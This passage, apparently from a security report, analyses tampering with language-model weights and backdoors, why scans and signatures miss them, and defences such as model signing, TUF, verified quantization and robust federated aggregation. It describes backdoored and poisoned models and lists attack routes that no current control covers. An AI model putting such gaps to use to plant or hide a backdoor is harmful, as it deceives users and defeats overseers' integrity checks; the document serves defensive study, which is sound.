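None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an attacker secretly altering the parameters of a model that other people were using. PoisonGPT came closest, but it was a demonstration. Either real attackers seldom do this, or their changes go undetected.

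The malicious uploads are the best evidence that attackers rarely tamper with weights. Their publishers controlled every file in their repositories, including the weights, and still relied on scripts and templates. They had good reason to, because a password stealer works as soon as it runs, and a template takes minutes to write and can be corrected the same afternoon, as Mir2k's was. A backdoor in the weights has to be built and tested, and the attacker gains nothing from it until somebody lets the model run commands or acts on its answers.

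Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, since ProjectDiscovery trained its backdoored coding model for $8. But criminals have had easier options. That could change if hubs begin to routinely block malicious templates, because checking a template would not detect a backdoor in the weights.

The methods that found these attacks could not have found altered weights. The malspark scan examined 572,184 chat templates and looked for surplus data in files. *Trust at Inference Time*, a similar study of GGUF templates by the security company Splunk, deliberately excluded weights. The rate of five malicious models in 3.27 million (about one in 650,000) therefore measures how common certain kinds of malware are on Hugging Face, but provides almost no evidence of how many models have a backdoor in their weights.

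Malicious code leaves traces outside the model, such as a new program on the disk or a connection to an unfamiliar server. Altered weights may show up only as wrong answers, which language models also give when nobody has tampered with them. A backdoor produces no wrong answers until its trigger appears.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on detection. Suppose there have been N real cases, and each had a probability d of being discovered and confirmed. If the cases are independent, the chance that none of them has come to light is

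(1 − d)ᴺ

If each real case had a 50% chance of being discovered, five cases would all stay hidden only about 3% of the time, so an absence of confirmed cases would be good evidence that there had been very few. If the chance were 1%, even 100 cases would all stay hidden about 37% of the time. Nobody has measured this chance, but it is probably much closer to 1% for a well-made backdoor in a model that few people have examined.

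Tampering with weights is probably rare among criminals who want quick money from many victims, because the methods they are seen using don't involve weights. It is less clear that such tampering is rare among insiders or governments that want to influence one organisation's model, because they have a reason to stay hidden and no need to publish anything on a hub. The interference at ByteDance disrupted training, which gave the team a reason to investigate, but an insider planting a backdoor would have taken care to let the training succeed.

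Surveying the weights would help decide between the two explanations. Many GGUF files are supposed to be plain conversions of a known model, so a researcher could repeat the conversion with the same settings and compare the numbers. Faisal reports that Hugging Face hosts 226,310 GGUF repositories with 2.56 petabytes of weights, or about 11 gigabytes each. The malspark tool can check a model without downloading all of it, because the template and any surplus data are near the beginning and end of the file. Comparing weights would require reading every file in full, which would take about 30 days at one gigabyte per second. That would be hard for an independent researcher, but Hugging Face could do it. The survey would find unexplained changes in supposed copies, but not in fine-tuned or abliterated models.

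## What signing and checking an update can establish

In many of the flaws and incidents described above, a program loaded a file without checking who had made it or whether anyone had changed it since. A digital signature lets a program check both for a finished model, but it can't show what the parameters do. It also gives little protection during training, when the attacker may be a legitimate participant.

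### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a checksum for which nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same value. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit value for a file of any size.

The user still needs a trustworthy source for the correct hash, and the Caffe Model Zoo's editable wiki was not one. The publisher can also sign the release, using a secret private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the private key can produce one that passes. The user then has to obtain the right public key only once, instead of finding a trustworthy hash for every release.

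### Signing a release

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign models, from the Open Source Security Foundation. Suppose a bus company releases its trip model as a file of weights, a configuration file and a script that prepares the inputs:

1. The company computes a hash of each file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
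3. It signs the manifest with its private key and saves the result as a separate signature file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
4. It publishes the model and the signature file on a hub.
5. A user downloads both and checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the bus company.
6. The user's software hashes each downloaded file, compares the results with the manifest, and loads the model only if they all match.

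The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends doing the last check immediately before loading. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also advises publishers to sign as early as possible.

Checking a large model during download takes less time than checking it afterwards. Kliukovkin's *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found in tests with 140 gigabytes of data that hashing during a 37-minute download added less than 0.1% to the time, while reading all the data again afterwards added 53%. However, if the data is hashed only during download, another program with access to the disk could alter the files before they are loaded.

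A publisher can manage its own keys or use Sigstore, which issues a short-lived certificate to someone who logs in with an existing account and records the signing in a public log. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signed models automatically at upload. This saves publishers from guarding a long-lived key. But someone who took over a publisher's account could presumably also get a valid signature, and the owner would have to notice the entry in the log to detect it.

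### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files, but not that the model was clean when it was signed. Huynh and Hardouin could have validly signed PoisonGPT under the misspelled name "EleuterAI". A program that accepts any valid signature would then have loaded the model, while one that requires EleutherAI's key would have rejected it.

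Checking a signature can detect only changes made after the model was signed. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, according to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication, and suggests making a signed record at both points.

The signature must also cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers often sign the weights but leave out templates and configuration files. Mir2k's switch to malicious chat templates would not have invalidated such a signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) raises a similar problem with adapters in systems that combine them with models and templates at run time. Each part can have a valid signature even though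 nobody has signed or tested the combination.

### Compressed copies

Many people run a quantized copy of a model, which stores each weight in about four bits instead of 16. Someone other than the developer usually makes this copy, and the developer's signature doesn't match the new file. The person who made the copy can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that an attacker's signature on a backdoored copy is just as valid.

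A better check is to repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare the hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough information to repeat the conversion. The GGUF format has no field for details of the software build, which can affect the converted file.

The researchers then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. The model pages gave enough information to reproduce only one. Seven matched exactly on an ordinary PC processor once the researchers supplied two missing details: the number format used for each block of weights, and whether the compiler had fused multiplication and addition into one step, which changes the rounding. With fusing switched off, different types of processor produced the same results for the main formats tested, with no measurable loss of quality.

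These results complicate the survey of GGUF weights suggested earlier, because a copy may differ from a fresh conversion even if nobody tampered with it. Liu and Tsai tested whether statistics could separate rounding differences from tampering. Their tests could miss random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights, and they missed a targeted edit entirely. The smallest edit in *TrojanMaxxing* changed only 0.0003% of a model's weights, so a defender would need an exact match. Even an exact match only shows that nobody tampered with the conversion, which would also copy any backdoor in the original.

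### Old versions and stolen keys

Suppose the bus company discovers a backdoor in version 3 of its model and releases a clean version 4. The signature on version 3 is still valid. An attacker who controls the download server can give users version 3 again (a rollback attack) or hide version 4 from them (a freeze attack). Kliukovkin notes that checking the signer's identity does not stop either attack.

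The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates, deals with this by dividing the work among several keys:

| Key | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Targets | The hashes of the released files |
| Snapshot | A list of the current versions of the signed records |
| Timestamp | A short record pointing to the latest snapshot, which expires soon |
| Root | The list of valid keys, including replacements |

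The user's software rejects expired records and any version number lower than one it has already accepted. If the timestamp lasts a day, an attacker without the timestamp key can hide version 4 for at most about a day before the software detects that the timestamp has expired.

Dividing the work among several keys also limits what a thief can do with one of them. A thief who steals only the timestamp key, which has to be online, can keep users on an old version but cannot approve a new model. The company can keep the root and targets keys offline and require, say, two of three people to sign. If someone steals a targets key, the company can use the root keys to replace it, though this doesn't remove a poisoned model that users have already loaded.

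Signing a model does not by itself provide TUF's protections. Kliukovkin has proposed signature checks for KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of machines. The proposed policy would check the signer, the model's name and, where available, its version, but how to confirm that a model is recent remains an open question. In strict mode, the system would refuse to start if the signature were missing, because an attacker who controls the storage could delete it.

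### How many models are signed

The latest count of signed commits across a whole model hub seems to be from 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined 2.02 million commits to about 100,000 Hugging Face models. About 1,240 of the commits, or 0.06%, were signed, and Hugging Face marked 296 of those signatures as valid. The researchers couldn't find out why the others failed because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' public keys. For comparison, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.87 billion public code commits.

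These figures count signatures on individual commits and predate the OpenSSF format. Some large publishers have since adopted that format. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models, although its *Signature verification* page still describes the feature as experimental.

Nobody appears to have measured how many users verify a model before loading it. Kliukovkin reports that checks before loading are still manual. As a rough comparison from ordinary software, *Nothing Breaks* (2026) looked at 9,659 changes that AI coding agents had made to files for automating builds and releases, and found that only 23 mentioned a tool for verifying signatures. Some of the projects involved may verify signatures elsewhere.

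Requiring signatures has worked better than leaving them optional. Maven Central, which distributes Java software and requires signatures, had them on 97.1% of its files in 2023. The other three registries in the 2024 study had them on at most 1%. Even SolarWinds, a major software supply-chain attack discovered in 2020, had no discernible effect on signing rates. But about a quarter of Maven Central's signatures failed verification, nearly always because of a problem with the public key, such as expiry.

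### Proofs about hidden updates

In federated learning, a signature lets the server confirm which client sent an update and that nobody altered it on the way, but a malicious client can sign a malicious update. The phone that sent a change of 297 to the bus model could have signed it, and the server would have found the signature valid.

The server therefore has to check the update itself, which secure aggregation prevents. RoFL, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, lets a client prove that its hidden update obeys a size limit. For each parameter, the client sends a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The server can't read the value inside, and the client can't change it later. In simplified form, a commitment is

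C = g^Δ · h^r

Here Δ is the change to the parameter, r is a secret random number, and g and h are public elements of a mathematical group chosen so that nobody can feasibly recover Δ from C. Multiplying two commitments adds the values inside. If two phones commit to changes of +2 and −1, using random numbers a and b, the product is

(g² · hᵃ) · (g⁻¹ · hᵇ) = g¹ · hᵃ⁺ᵇ

Each client commits to its update and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the committed values are within the clipping limit. The server can combine the clients' commitments into a commitment to the total of their updates and compare it with the total from secure aggregation, so a client can't prove that one update is small and then send a different one. With such proofs, Gboard's server could enforce the limit even on a tampered phone.

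The proofs take a lot of computation for large models. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) explains that the time needed to make and check them grows in proportion to the number of parameters, while their length grows only with the logarithm of that number. Going from a million parameters to a billion would take about 1,000 times as much computation but make the proof only about 1.5 times as long. The client still has to send one commitment per parameter. Lycklama and colleagues found that RoFL could handle models of the size used in real federated systems, but these are far smaller than large language models. Rules such as the median would be even harder to apply to hidden updates, because they would require much more demanding cryptography.

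### Published evidence in PoCQ

Some federations, such as those made up of hospitals, have no central server to check updates. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) proposed a system in which participants check one another and publish the evidence for their decisions.

Each participant first publishes a signed hash of its update and the size of the change to each of the model's weight matrices. Once everyone has done this, each participant reveals its update to four to six others, who act as validators. An attacker therefore can't adjust its update after seeing the honest ones from the same round.

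A validator compares the update with the median of the other updates it holds, including its own. In the experiments, it rejected an update if the change in at least two of the four matrices was more than 2.5 times the median size or less than a tenth of it. It also rejected updates that pointed clearly in the opposite direction to the median. The validator publishes the figures behind its vote. Anyone can recompute the size test from public records, and a participant whose update fails can demand the data behind the direction test.

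Abed and colleagues tested PoCQ on images of colon tissue with 20 participants, four of them malicious. The table gives the results when the participants' data differed:

| Attack | Malicious updates excluded | Accuracy with plain averaging | Accuracy with PoCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Random noise | 93% | 74.7% | 76.8% |
| All signs reversed | 91% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Fang | 7.5% | 76.8% | 76.4% |
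| Min-Max | 5% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 0% | 77.0% | 76.7% |

PoCQ detected the two crude attacks but missed nearly all the updates designed to resemble honest ones. Those updates did little harm even with plain averaging, so the experiment doesn't show whether PoCQ could withstand a stronger attack of the same kind. None of the five attacks planted a backdoor.

Publishing evidence worked better against dishonest validators. When three, six or nine of the 20 participants voted against every update they checked, PoCQ identified and removed them all without removing an honest participant. It also caught participants who resubmitted an old update or copied someone else's exactly, but not those who altered a copy slightly.

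For a model with only 1.66 million parameters, validation took 125 milliseconds per participant in each round, and the whole protocol added about 8% to the round's time. PoCQ also depends on an honest majority. When eight participants reversed the signs of their updates, accuracy was still 77.6%. With ten, the attackers could control the median, PoCQ excluded 96% of honest updates, and accuracy fell to 13.2%.

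### Attested hardware and recomputation

Another approach is to check how a participant produced its update. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement of which program it ran and on which inputs. A server could accept updates only from devices whose statements name the approved training program. The device's owner could then still poison the training data but could not alter the update directly. The server's operator would have to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody had broken into the protected area.

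Companies can use similar statements before deploying a finished model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes an automatic gate that checks signed claims about how a model was trained and released, but the paper classes backdoored models as hard to verify. A truthful record of training on poisoned data would pass this gate unless someone recognised the data as poisoned.

A verifier without special hardware can repeat some of the work. If a participant falsifies m of N steps and the verifier repeats k steps chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false step is about

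1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

Repeating 300 randomly chosen training steps out of 10,000 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false step if 100 are false, but only a 3% chance if one is. Sampling therefore works much better against slow attacks, such as Ersoy and colleagues' gradual backdoor, than against a single-round model replacement.

The verifier also needs the same inputs and exactly reproducible arithmetic. The inputs may be available when volunteers train on public text, but federated learning is designed to keep them private.

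### Controls for each route of attack

| Route | Most useful control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a file on a hub or during download | Signature on every file, from a named publisher | Changes made before signing |
| Using a stolen hub token | The same, with a signing key kept elsewhere | Hubs that sign automatically at upload |
| Supplying an old signed version | TUF | Delay until the timestamp expires |
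| Using a stolen signing key | TUF, with several signers and replaceable keys | Models already loaded |
| Tampering while quantizing a model | Repeating the conversion | Backdoors in the original |
| Publishing one's own poisoned model | None | – |
| Changing weights in memory after loading | None of those in this section | – |
| Sending one huge federated update | Size limit, with RoFL if updates are hidden | Small updates |
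| Planting a backdoor through small federated updates | None that is reliable | – |
| Altering one stage of a distributed model | Attested hardware or repeating a sample of steps | Broken hardware, unchecked steps |
| Malicious insider with signing rights | None | – |

An insider who can change the weights and sign the release can give tampered files a genuine signature, and they will pass the signature check. Requiring a second signature helps only if the second signer can judge the model, and no one can tell from a list of hashes what the weights do. The second signer could instead repeat the last part of the training from an earlier signed checkpoint. That could expose a change made after the checkpoint but not one made before it, and repeating the whole run would take about as much compute as the original training.
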